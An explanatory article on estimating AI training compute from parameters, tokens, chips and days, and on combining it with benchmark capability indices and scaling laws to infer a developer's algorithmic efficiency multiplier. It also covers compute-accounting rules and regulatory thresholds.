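# How Reported Training Compute, Set Beside Measured Capability, Reveals an AI Developer's Algorithmic Efficiency

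## What training compute, capability and algorithmic efficiency mean

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Researchers use it to measure the size of a training effort, and in recent years governments have also begun to ask for it. The European Union's *Model Documentation Form*, for instance, has a box for it, with 2.4 × 10^25 floating point operations (FLOP) as the sample entry. Such an entry contains no code or description of a method, so it is not obvious how it could disclose a secret.

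Reported training compute can reveal a developer's algorithmic efficiency because outsiders can usually test the model too, and they know roughly how much compute a publicly documented method would need to reach the same test results. If the developer used a tenth of that amount, it has probably found better algorithms or better data than the public has. Outsiders can then infer that an improvement exists and roughly how large it is, but not what it consists of. How much this matters depends on how precise the inference is and on what a rival could do with the result.

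### Training runs, parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters. A big model has hundreds of billions of parameters or more, and their values are random at the start of a training run. The chips then feed text through the model, compare its prediction of the next piece of text with what came next, and slightly adjust the parameters in the direction that would have improved the prediction. They repeat this over many pieces of text, often trillions.

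Tokens are pieces of text, either words or parts of words. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) split 16.2 billion words from web pages into 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

A FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Processing each token takes more FLOP when the model has more parameters, so a larger model and a longer text both raise the total. The totals are so large that people write them as powers of ten, such as 10^25, which is a one followed by 25 zeros. FLOP is easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip works. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2025) compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled and a chip's performance to the car's speed, which isn't enough on its own to work out the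 distance.

There is no agreed standard for which operations to count. Pistillo and colleagues explain that most estimates cover only the final training run, which produces the released model, and leave out test runs. They usually leave out later fine-tuning as well. The EU's AI Act counts more, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. Researchers usually use the narrower count. This matters for secrecy because developers use a great deal of compute on experiments to find better methods, and the figure for the final run excludes that compute but reflects the benefit of whatever the experiments found.

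### Scaling laws

None of this would reveal anything if performance rose and fell unpredictably with compute. Kaplan and colleagues, most of them then at OpenAI, showed that it does not. They trained many models, the largest about two million times the size of the smallest, and measured each one's loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next token (lower is better). Loss fell along a smooth curve as they added parameters, data or compute. For compute, with the model's size well chosen, the relation was approximately

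loss ∝ compute^(−0.05)

which means that ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%. Some of the trends held over more than seven orders of magnitude. A regularity like this is a scaling law. Details such as whether the model was deep and narrow or shallow and wide made little difference.

The law describes a particular recipe, meaning a combination of algorithms and training data, and changing the recipe can move the curve. The best-known early case came two years later from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) studied how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more text. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended putting most of any increase into size, so that a developer with ten times the compute would make the model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as many tokens.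 Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that size and data should grow in equal proportion, which means about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to a setting that controls how quickly parameter adjustments shrink during training. The earlier work had used the same schedule for every run, which made shorter runs look worse than they needed to be.

DeepMind then tested the conclusion against its existing model, Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text. The new model, Chinchilla, used the same compute, about 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, but had a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the training text. Chinchilla averaged 67.5% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, more than seven points above Gopher.

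DeepMind published the explanation. If it had published only the compute and exam results for the two models, a competitor would have seen that the same amount of compute now produced a clearly better model. The competitor would have known that DeepMind had found a useful improvement but not what it was, even though it can be described in one sentence.

Loss is a technical measure. People outside a laboratory usually judge models by benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks) or by a capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explains a scaling law in lay terms by imagining a $1 million model that solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model that solves 40% and a $100 million model that solves 60%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the relevant pattern,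 in which each equal gain in capability costs several times more than the last.

### A curve shifted to the left

A graph can show training compute on the horizontal axis, marked in powers of ten, and capability on the vertical axis. If someone trains a small, a medium and a large model with the same well-documented recipe, called the baseline recipe, the three results lie on a rising line.

Now a developer invents a better recipe. Its models also lie on a rising line, but the line sits further to the left, because each level of capability takes less compute. Put a finger on one of the developer's models. Move straight to the right, staying at the same height, until you hit the baseline's line, and then drop down to the axis. The number there is the model's effective compute, the training compute that the baseline recipe would have needed to reach the same capability. Divide it by the compute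 the developer actually used and you have the efficiency multiplier:

efficiency multiplier = effective compute ÷ actual training compute

If a model took 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to train and the baseline recipe would have needed 2.4 × 10^26 to match its capability, the multiplier is 10. A post in Gradient Updates, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, explains effective compute with the same picture. The shift can also be read vertically, as more capability for the same compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress in both directions.

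Researchers use several names for the multiplier, such as "compute multiplier" and "compute-equivalent gain", and inside a laboratory they can measure it directly. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) does this for optimisers, the rules that turn a model's errors into adjustments of its parameters. It trains models of several sizes with a baseline optimiser and again with a new one, joins the baseline's results into a curve, and reads off how much compute the baseline would have needed to match the new optimiser's loss. Outsiders cannot rerun a company's recipe at other sizes, so they have only a public curve and a single point for each model the company releases. Without the training compute they cannot plot even that point, because they know only the model's measured capability.

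Loss falls so slowly as training compute grows that a small difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. If a new recipe gives a loss 5% lower than the baseline's from the same compute, then under Kaplan and colleagues' exponent the baseline would need about 2.8 times as much compute to match it.

The two lines also need not be parallel. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) therefore defines the gain as a function of compute, so a single multiplier is meaningful only at a stated scale. Its experiments compared a modern Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design, the LSTM. According to the post in Epoch AI's newsletter, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16 FLOP.

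The multiplier also combines every difference between two training recipes. The newsletter post's writer, speaking personally and not for Epoch AI, suspects that much of what the field calls algorithmic progress is really better training data. Some of it may come from distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, usually without counting the stronger model's compute. A high multiplier is therefore evidence of some advantage, though calling all of it "algorithmic efficiency" is slightly generous.

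Companies sometimes announce a multiplier themselves. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says the company fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and found that its new recipe could match an earlier model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. It credits changes to architecture, optimisation and data curation but doesn't describe them. *Life After Llama*, a news report on the release, lists the model's parameter count, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed. Meta evidently thought the size of the gain was good publicity but wanted to keep the details secret.

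### Algorithmic insights and why developers guard them

Meta kept back what security researchers call algorithmic insights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, defines these as novel techniques, methods or design know-how that materially improve AI systems, for instance in efficiency or capability. The definition covers discoveries about training, such as the Transformer or the right balance of size and data, as well as improvements to an existing model that take little compute and ways of running a finished model faster. It excludes raw datasets and model weights (the values of the parameters after training), but includes new methods of cleaning data.

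Insights are valuable because a developer can use them again. Stolen weights give a thief one working model immediately, whereas a thief who steals a training method must still train a model but can apply the method to every later one, given enough chips, data and engineers. Amodei writes that every frontier company regularly finds improvements of this kind, often worth about 1.2 times the compute, sometimes 2 times and occasionally 10 times. At the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025, he spoke of "$100 million secrets that are a few lines of code" and said he was sure people were trying to steal them, according to CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*.

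In the RAND account, how easily an insight leaks depends partly on its complexity, because a person can memorize a short idea but not a training system of tens of thousands of lines. It also depends on how many employees need the insight to do their jobs, and on whether it is held in code, in documents or in people's heads. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between how valuable an insight is and how easy it is to protect, and some of the most important ones are short enough to leak in a conversation at a party. A thief gains more from an insight that transfers well to other systems and stays ahead of what others discover independently for longer.

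The remaining property, observability, is the extent to which outsiders can detect an insight by watching the system, and it bears most on compute reporting. Once reasoning models were on sale, everyone could see the idea behind them, which is to work through a problem step by step before answering. Outsiders may also be able to partly guess a model's architecture from its benchmark results, its outputs and the speed of its replies. A subtle training trick, by contrast, may leave no obvious trace. A published compute figure lets outsiders estimate the trick's effect on the compute needed for training, though only in combination with the developer's other advantages, and the trick itself stays hidden. A multiplier of 10 could therefore come from one large discovery or from a dozen small ones.

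Amodei's essay contains an informal example of the inference, using dollars instead of FLOP. The Chinese company DeepSeek had reported that its V3 model cost about $6 million to train. Amodei compared that figure with the model's performance and the usual yearly fall in costs. He concluded that DeepSeek's efficiency was on trend at best, so it was not hiding an extraordinary breakthrough. He said only that his own company's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's to train (I won't give an exact number)". He did not explain why he withheld the number. It may have been ordinary commercial reticence, but an exact number would have let DeepSeek assess his company's efficiency in the same way.

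### Why governments ask for training compute

Governments still ask for the figure because few other facts are as easy to use in a rule. Authorities can count compute, developers can estimate it before a run begins, and anyone can compare it with a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) adds that data centre operators may be able to verify it. Pistillo and colleagues point out that large amounts of compute cost millions of dollars, so a high threshold exempts universities and small firms. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) notes that the EU presumes a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and that a United States order, since revoked, required reports above 10^26. Treaty designers care most about timing. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) favours compute limits partly because they allow authorities to step in before a dangerous capability exists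 to be tested. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes agreements under which inspectors would have to verify all computing capacity above the limit. Hardly anyone in this literature treats compute as a precise measure of danger, and Ansari calls thresholds only a useful pre-screen. One reason is that as a developer's algorithms become more efficient, a model of a given capability needs less compute, until eventually it falls below the threshold.

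## Working out total compute from tokens, parameters, chips and days

Many developers never state their total training compute, but outsiders can calculate it if the developer publishes other facts that look less sensitive. One method uses the size of the model and the amount of training text, and the other uses the chips and how long they ran. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele et al., 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), explains both as ways for developers to report compute to regulators.

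### From parameters and tokens

The shorter formula is

C = 6 × N × D

where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training run. The 6 comes from counting arithmetic steps. To predict the next token, the chips do roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, which makes 2 FLOP. They then work backwards through the model to find out how to adjust each parameter, and this takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP. Each token therefore costs about 6 FLOP per parameter.

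DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives both inputs in its abstract, 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The parameter count in the formula should include only active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, so much of it consists of separate blocks ("experts"), and each token passes through only a few of them. Using the model's total of 671 billion parameters would give 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is 18 times too high and well above the EU's threshold of 10^25.

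The formula ignores some of the computation in attention, the part of a Transformer that relates each token to the ones before it. This computation grows with the length of the text. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, Erben and colleagues compare the formula's result, 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a detailed calculation that gives 4.06 × 10^25. The formula's result is about 6% lower. The error would be larger for the few developers that train mostly on very long documents.

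Researchers use this shortcut routinely. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on multilingual training data, uses 6 × N × D to estimate the training compute of its own models and of other open models it compares them with. For Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, it reports 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP.

If a developer leaves out the token count, readers may be able to work it out from other figures. *Hugging Carbon* (2026), which estimates the carbon emissions of training across many models, infers missing token counts from the size of the dataset and the number of passes over it, or from the number of training steps. A technical report can easily include enough information for this by accident. For example, a table of training settings in Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the length of the warm-up, an opening phase in which the adjustments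 to the parameters gradually get larger, as 178.53 billion tokens, or 0.75% of training. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a total of 23.8 trillion tokens. Reflection also states this total openly, but a company that wanted to hide it would have to remove the warm-up row as well.

The token count should include repeats, because the chips do the same work on a token whether or not the model has seen it before. The count can therefore be larger than the dataset. Reflection had 13.7 trillion unique tokens and repeated some of them to reach 23.8 trillion, so its compute should be calculated from the 23.8 trillion.

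According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), one advantage of training compute is that it combines the number of parameters and the number of training examples into a single number. Anyone who knows the compute and one of these inputs can work out the other. Releasing a model's weights reveals its parameter count, so a developer that releases the weights and reports the compute also discloses roughly how much text it used.

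### From chips and days

The other formula is

C = G × T × P × U

where G is the number of chips, T is the time they ran in seconds, P is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second and U is utilisation, the share of that peak which the training run achieved. The manufacturer publishes the peak speed. For Nvidia's H100, Erben and colleagues put it close to 10^15 FLOP per second when the chip works with 16-bit numbers, and roughly twice that with less precise 8-bit numbers.

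Utilisation is always well below 100%, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier steps in the calculation. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as the usual range for language models.

DeepSeek reports chip time, so its utilisation follows from the two formulas together. Pre-training, the main phase in which the model learns from the 14.8 trillion tokens, took 2.664 million GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. The chips were H800s, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips but the same peak speed as the H100 for this kind of arithmetic. The calculation has three steps:

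- 2.664 million hours × 3,600 ≈ 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds
- 9.6 × 10^9 chip-seconds × 10^15 FLOP per second ≈ 9.6 × 10^24 FLOP at full speed
- 3.3 × 10^24 ÷ 9.6 × 10^24 ≈ 34% utilisation

The result is a utilisation of about 34%, which is normal, but the figure depends on which peak speed one divides by. DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for part of its arithmetic, and measured against the 8-bit peak, utilisation was only about 17%. Multiplying the 8-bit peak by 34% would therefore give twice the true compute.

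If DeepSeek had published only its chip time, an outsider would have had to guess the utilisation. The usual range of 20% to 60% gives a total between 1.9 and 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and the real figure is near the middle. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough for both, and the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

### The same calculation for a 2026 model

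Reflection gives all of these quantities for Beam, a mixture-of-experts model whose weights it released in October 2026, as Marshall (2026), in *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens*, reported. Beam has 23.4 billion active parameters and Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training took

6 × (23.4 × 10^9) × (23.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

which is almost exactly what DeepSeek-V3 took two years earlier. Reflection ran 6,144 of Nvidia's GB300 chips for 21.9 days and uses a 16-bit peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second for each. At full speed the chips would have done 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so utilisation over the whole period was about 13%.

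Reflection reports a utilisation of 21%, which is higher than the 13% from the formulas because it describes the run when everything was working. The job had to recover from interruptions 103 times, and after a typical restart it needed about half an hour to get back to 90% of its normal speed. Including those slow periods, the average is 18%, but this still covers only the time when the chips were executing training steps. Reflection also reports that 77% of the run's total time went into steps it kept, a measure called "goodput". The rest went on failures, lost work and 1.7 days when the company used the cluster for something else. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives 14%, close to the 13% from the formulas.

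Applying the 21% utilisation figure to 21.9 days gives 5.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about 1.6 times too high. Published utilisation figures tend to describe good conditions, so anyone who takes them at face value will tend to overestimate compute and therefore underestimate algorithmic efficiency.

### What each figure gives away on its own

The inputs are informative even before anyone multiplies them. The table includes two more models, whose figures come from *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

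| Model | Active parameters | Total parameters | Tokens | Pre-training compute (FLOP) | Tokens per active parameter | Share of parameters active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 400 | 5.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 13 billion | 284 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2,460 | 4.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | 1.6 trillion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 | 670 | 3.1% |
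| Beam | 23.4 billion | 501.3 billion | 23.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1,020 | 4.7% |

**Tokens per parameter.** DeepMind trained Chinchilla on about 20 tokens per parameter, which it judged to be the best balance. Developers now use far more. Qwen3-1.7B, another model in the UberWeb comparison, had about 21,000. A smaller model trained for longer uses more training compute to reach a given level but needs less compute each time someone runs it, so a high ratio suggests the developer expects heavy use or wants the model to fit on cheap hardware. It also means the developer could have reached the same capability with less training compute, so its efficiency multiplier will understate how good its methods are. The comparison with Chinchilla is only rough for the models in the table, because Chinchilla used all its parameters for every token and the best ratio for a mixture-of-experts model may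 be different.

The share of parameters that are active shows how sparse a developer has made its mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek cut this share from 5.5% in V3 to 3.1% in V4-Pro. A rival learns from this that training at such a ratio can produce a good model, which could help it avoid some failed experiments. The ratio doesn't reveal how DeepSeek kept the training stable or spread the work evenly over the experts.

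Sparsity has a cost that FLOP counts don't show. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), researchers trained small models with different numbers of experts and found that average utilisation fell from 35.7% with one expert to 22.0% with 32. In matched comparisons, the 32-expert models needed 1.69 times as many GPU-hours. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) puts the trade-off into a formula for two models that reach the same quality, one a mixture of experts and the other dense, meaning that it uses all its parameters for every token:

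H(MoE) ÷ H(dense) = [F(MoE) ÷ F(dense)] × [R(dense) ÷ R(MoE)]

H is GPU-hours, F is the useful FLOP needed to reach the target quality, and R is the useful FLOP a chip performs per hour. The first bracket on the right measures algorithmic efficiency, and the second measures the hardware slowdown. If the slowdown is 1.69, as in the multilingual experiments, a sparse model would have to reach its target with about 40% fewer FLOP to break even on chip time.

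The same formula separates two kinds of secret. Better algorithms reduce the FLOP a developer needs, while better systems engineering raises utilisation, so each chip-hour yields more FLOP. The compute total alone doesn't reveal the quality of the engineering, because 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP is the same amount of arithmetic whether the chips did it quickly or slowly. If the developer also reports the chips and days it used, outsiders can estimate both its algorithmic efficiency and its utilisation.

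For example, over the whole run each of Reflection's chips averaged about 2.9 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, compared with 3.4 × 10^14 for each of DeepSeek's, although Reflection's had more than twice the peak speed at 16 bits. This comparison is unfair to Reflection's engineers, because 8-bit arithmetic sped up DeepSeek's training, and its reported total of GPU-hours may leave out interruptions, since it is exactly 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens multiplied by 14.8. But Reflection probably had room to improve. *Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (2026), which describes a way of dividing a model among chips, reports 13 × 10^18 FLOP per second for a model with 2 trillion parameters on 12,288 GB300s. That is about 1.1 × 10^15 per chip, more than twice Beam's steady rate, though part of the gap may come from differences in the model or the number format.

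**Duration.** The number of days is a poor guide to total compute without the number of chips. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that its model, though much smaller than Beam, took about 23 days to pre-train, a day longer than Beam did. Its developers used at most 512 older A100 chips, for about 235,000 GPU-hours at 21% utilisation, which comes to 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Reflection did 60 times as much computation in slightly less time. Erben and colleagues note that state-of-the-art runs usually last two to four months, so duration varies far less between developers than the number of chips does. Meta used 16,384 H100s for Llama 3.1 405B, eight times as many chips as DeepSeek's 2,048, and by July 2024 xAI had a cluster of 100,000.

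If a developer discloses the training duration and the number and type of chips, the only unknown is utilisation, which usually falls within a range spanning a factor of three. But the chip count should include only the chips in use. Reflection used 64 of the 72 chips in each rack for the job and kept the rest as spares, so counting all 72 would overestimate compute by an eighth.

Erben and colleagues judged model design and dataset size more sensitive for companies to disclose than utilisation, and partly for that reason they mainly recommend the chip-based method for regulation. But they also suggest that developers report both estimates, so that a regulator can check one against the other and use the geometric mean. (In an annex, they recommend the harmonic mean instead. When the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the choice changes the answer by little more than 1%.) Reporting both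 makes the figures harder to fake, but it conflicts with the aim of protecting sensitive information, because a developer that submits both estimates with their workings discloses every quantity in the table, as well as its utilisation.

### Which computation counts

Everything so far concerns pre-training. Until recently, pre-training used nearly all the compute, so it made little difference whether a developer counted the rest. For V3, DeepSeek reported 2,664,000 GPU-hours for pre-training, 119,000 for teaching the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 (0.2% of the total) for post-training, the later phase that turns a text predictor into a useful assistant.

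For Beam, by contrast, Reflection followed pre-training by using about 10,500 chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts. That is about 294,000 chip-days, compared with 135,000 for pre-training, so the 6 × N × D figure leaves out most of the chip time that went into Beam. If the reinforcement learning chips had done useful arithmetic at the same average rate as in pre-training, they would have brought the total to about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, more than three times the 6 × N × D figure and just above the EU's threshold. The real total is probably lower, because around four fifths of the chips were generating the model's attempts while the others updated its parameters, and generating text usually makes poor use of a chip's arithmetic capacity.

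Whether to include the generated attempts depends on the accounting rule. Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training material that depends on that model's current state. Beam's reinforcement learning would count under this rule. Their example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP and training on it took about 10^11, so including self-play raises the total by a factor of around 500.

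The same rule leaves out abandoned runs and early experiments because they add to the developer's general knowledge rather than to one particular model. It also leaves out synthetic data (text that another model wrote) if the developer could reuse it elsewhere. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't fit well with the AI Act, which counts the compute used to generate it. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of minor operations that together make up less than 20% of the total. That is sensible when thresholds are powers of ten, but some models are very close to a threshold. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pre-training used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, only about 3% short of 10^25.

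*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes a much wider count, which would include all the computation a developer uses in a project, including experiments, discarded versions and the training of any "teacher" model used for distillation. It would exempt free resources from other organisations and work that only reduces risks to society. The main concern is that a developer could stay below a threshold by moving computation into a category the rules ignore. The paper criticises the guidelines of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for exempting discarded branches and recomputation, in which chips repeat earlier calculations to save memory. Repeating the whole forward pass would raise the 6 in the formula to 8.

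The two approaches differ widely on DeepSeek-V3, which DeepSeek trained using one of its R1 reasoning models as a teacher. Casper and colleagues argue that V3's total should include the cost of training R1, and they call the published figure misleadingly low. The JRC study's rules exclude the compute used to train the teacher. DeepSeek did state plainly that its figure excluded earlier research and experiments, so careful readers had no reason to take it for the cost of the whole project.

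The rule for what counts as training compute directly affects estimates of algorithmic efficiency. If a wider rule triples a model's reported compute while its benchmark scores stay the same, its efficiency multiplier drops to a third, unless the baseline's compute also rises under that rule. A narrow rule raises the multiplier of a developer that has moved work into a teacher model or a large synthetic dataset, because it leaves that compute out.

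Casper and colleagues also want developers to submit itemised accounts, with a justification for each estimate and exemption. This would make it harder to hide computation from a regulator, but it would also make a leak more damaging. A rival who obtained the accounts would see how the developer divides its compute between pre-training, reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which the rival couldn't learn from a single total.

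## Turning compute and benchmark scores into an efficiency estimate

On a graph of capability against compute, the compute figure gives a model's horizontal position. The vertical position has to come from benchmarks, and no single benchmark stays useful for long. OpenAI's early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was clearly better. OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would both get nearly everything right on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Two models released a few years apart may also have no benchmark in common.

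### One scale from many benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, deals with this by adapting a method from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Each model gets one number for its capability. Each benchmark gets two, a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

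where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its slope. (In the earlier formulas, C and D stood for compute and tokens.) The symbol σ is the sigmoid function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. More capable models score higher, but the curve flattens as it nears 100%.

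The slope determines how sharply a benchmark separates models. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the example of WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning tasks, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the scale Epoch AI now uses, but ARC-AGI has the steeper slope. A model with a capability of 150 should score 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 140 should score 39% and 25%. ARC-AGI is therefore better at telling similar models apart, but it stops being informative sooner, because going from 20% to 80% takes a capability gain of only about 13 points, compared with about 35 on WeirdML.

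A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together. It starts with every model and benchmark at zero and adjusts the values until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the number possible if every model had been tested on every benchmark. The gaps are tolerable because some models have been tested on both an easy benchmark and a hard one. Their results show how much harder the second is, so models tested on only one of the two can still be compared. Because the method depends on this overlap, Ho and colleagues left out any model with results on three benchmarks or fewer.

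The zero point is arbitrary because adding the same amount to every capability and every difficulty would not change the predictions. The paper sets WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On that scale, the original GPT-4 scores 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, GPT-4.5 2.09 and GPT-5 2.65.

The fit uses neither release dates nor training compute, which is essential for estimating efficiency. If the index were built on the assumption that larger training runs produce better models, using it to find out which developers achieved more capability with less compute would be circular.

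A single index score can't fully describe a model. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its score predicted on SWE-Bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern. Still, on benchmarks with more than 40 results, the index explained about 81% of the variation in scores on average, which is good for such a simple measure. The limits of a single score matter most for specialised models, because a model that excels in one narrow field would get a low index score, and outsiders would underestimate its developer's efficiency.

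### What changed in November 2026

Epoch AI applies the same approach in its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it updates as new results arrive. It sets the index's scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 points and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026, Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry changed its statistical method, as they explain in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (2026).

Epoch AI's new method still uses the sigmoid curve, but it estimates a probability distribution for each model, which is a range of plausible values with some more likely than others, instead of a single best-fitting value. Epoch AI reports the distribution's average and a 90% interval. The new method also allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others, and it includes only models with at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near 0% or 100% are weak evidence of how capable a model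 is.

Readers can now ask how likely one model is to be more capable than another. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a 72% probability of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% probability of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1. The scores themselves hardly changed, moving by about 1 point on average for models stronger than GPT-4.

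The new version also has weaknesses. It models the noise in scores with a beta distribution, a probability curve that excludes exactly 0% and 100%. Epoch AI therefore treats a perfect score as 99.9%, and Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. The new version also assigns no uncertainty to the two anchor models, so every other model's interval describes only its position relative to them.

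### Fitting the baseline's slope

Ho and colleagues relate capability to compute with a straight line:

C = k × log F + b

F is the training compute in FLOP, and the logarithm is natural. The slope k is the gain in capability each time compute grows by a factor of about 2.7. With their average k of 0.168, doubling compute adds about 0.12 to a model's score, and multiplying it by ten adds about 0.39.

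Measuring k requires models that differ only in compute. A line fitted through every model with a known compute figure comes out too steep, because newer models tend to have both more compute and better recipes, so the slope includes improvements that came from the recipe. Ho and colleagues got a slope of 0.22 when they fitted a line this way.

Their main method uses model families instead. Meta trained each generation of its Llama models in several sizes with the same algorithms and data, so differences in capability within a generation should come almost entirely from compute. Three generations had enough data, with four models in each, and gave slopes of 0.18 for the first Llama, 0.20 for Llama 2 and 0.12 for Llama 3.1. The efficiency estimate is sensitive to the average slope, 0.168, which comes from twelve models made by one company.

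Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from this analysis, because such models can be far better than their own compute would suggest.

With k settled, each model has its own value of b:

b = C − k × log F

The intercept b is the part of a model's capability that the amount of compute doesn't explain. If two developers use the same compute F and one gets a better model, the difference must be in b, so b measures the quality of the training recipe. Only differences in b are meaningful, because b itself is the capability the line would predict for a model trained with a single FLOP.

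### From a gap in scores to a multiplier

The efficiency multiplier follows in a few lines. A baseline recipe has quality b₀, and a developer with a better recipe has quality b. The developer used F and reached capability C. The baseline would need some larger amount, the effective compute E, to reach the same C:

- for the developer, C = k × log F + b
- for the baseline, C = k × log E + b₀
- setting the two equal, k × (log E − log F) = b − b₀
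- so E ÷ F = exp((b − b₀) ÷ k)

E ÷ F is the efficiency multiplier. The difference b − b₀ is also the vertical gap between the two lines, or how far the developer's model scores above what the baseline would reach with the same compute. An outsider can therefore find the multiplier without estimating b, by measuring this gap in index units, dividing it by k and taking the exponential.

Suppose Lab A reports that it trained a model with 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the sample figure in the EU's form. The model's benchmark scores place it at 2.0 on the index. The baseline for that amount of compute is 1.5, so the gap is 0.5, slightly less than the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

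- 0.5 ÷ 0.168 ≈ 2.98
- exp(2.98) ≈ 20
- 20 × 2.4 × 10^25 ≈ 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP (using the unrounded multiplier, 19.6)

Lab A's recipe is about 20 times as efficient as the baseline, which would have needed about 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP to produce an equally capable model. Calculating b for each gives the same answer. The logarithm of 2.4 × 10^25 is 58.44, which multiplied by 0.168 gives 9.82. Lab A's b is 2.0 − 9.82 = −7.82 and the baseline's is 1.5 − 9.82 = −8.32, again 0.5 apart.

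The effective compute of 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP comes only from the model's score and the baseline line, so a rival could have calculated it on the day the model went on sale, without Lab A's reported compute. But the rival couldn't tell how Lab A reached that score. Lab A might have used an ordinary recipe with 4.7 × 10^26 FLOP and a multiplier of 1, or a better recipe with a tenth of that compute and a multiplier of 10. Dividing the effective compute by the reported training compute gives the actual multiplier.

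Because the estimate grows exponentially with the index, each additional 0.1 on the index multiplies it by about 1.8. Small improvements to a recipe therefore barely change a model's score. One of the routine gains Amodei described, worth 1.2 times the compute, raises the score by only 0.03, so outsiders can realistically detect only the sum of many such gains, or one very big one.

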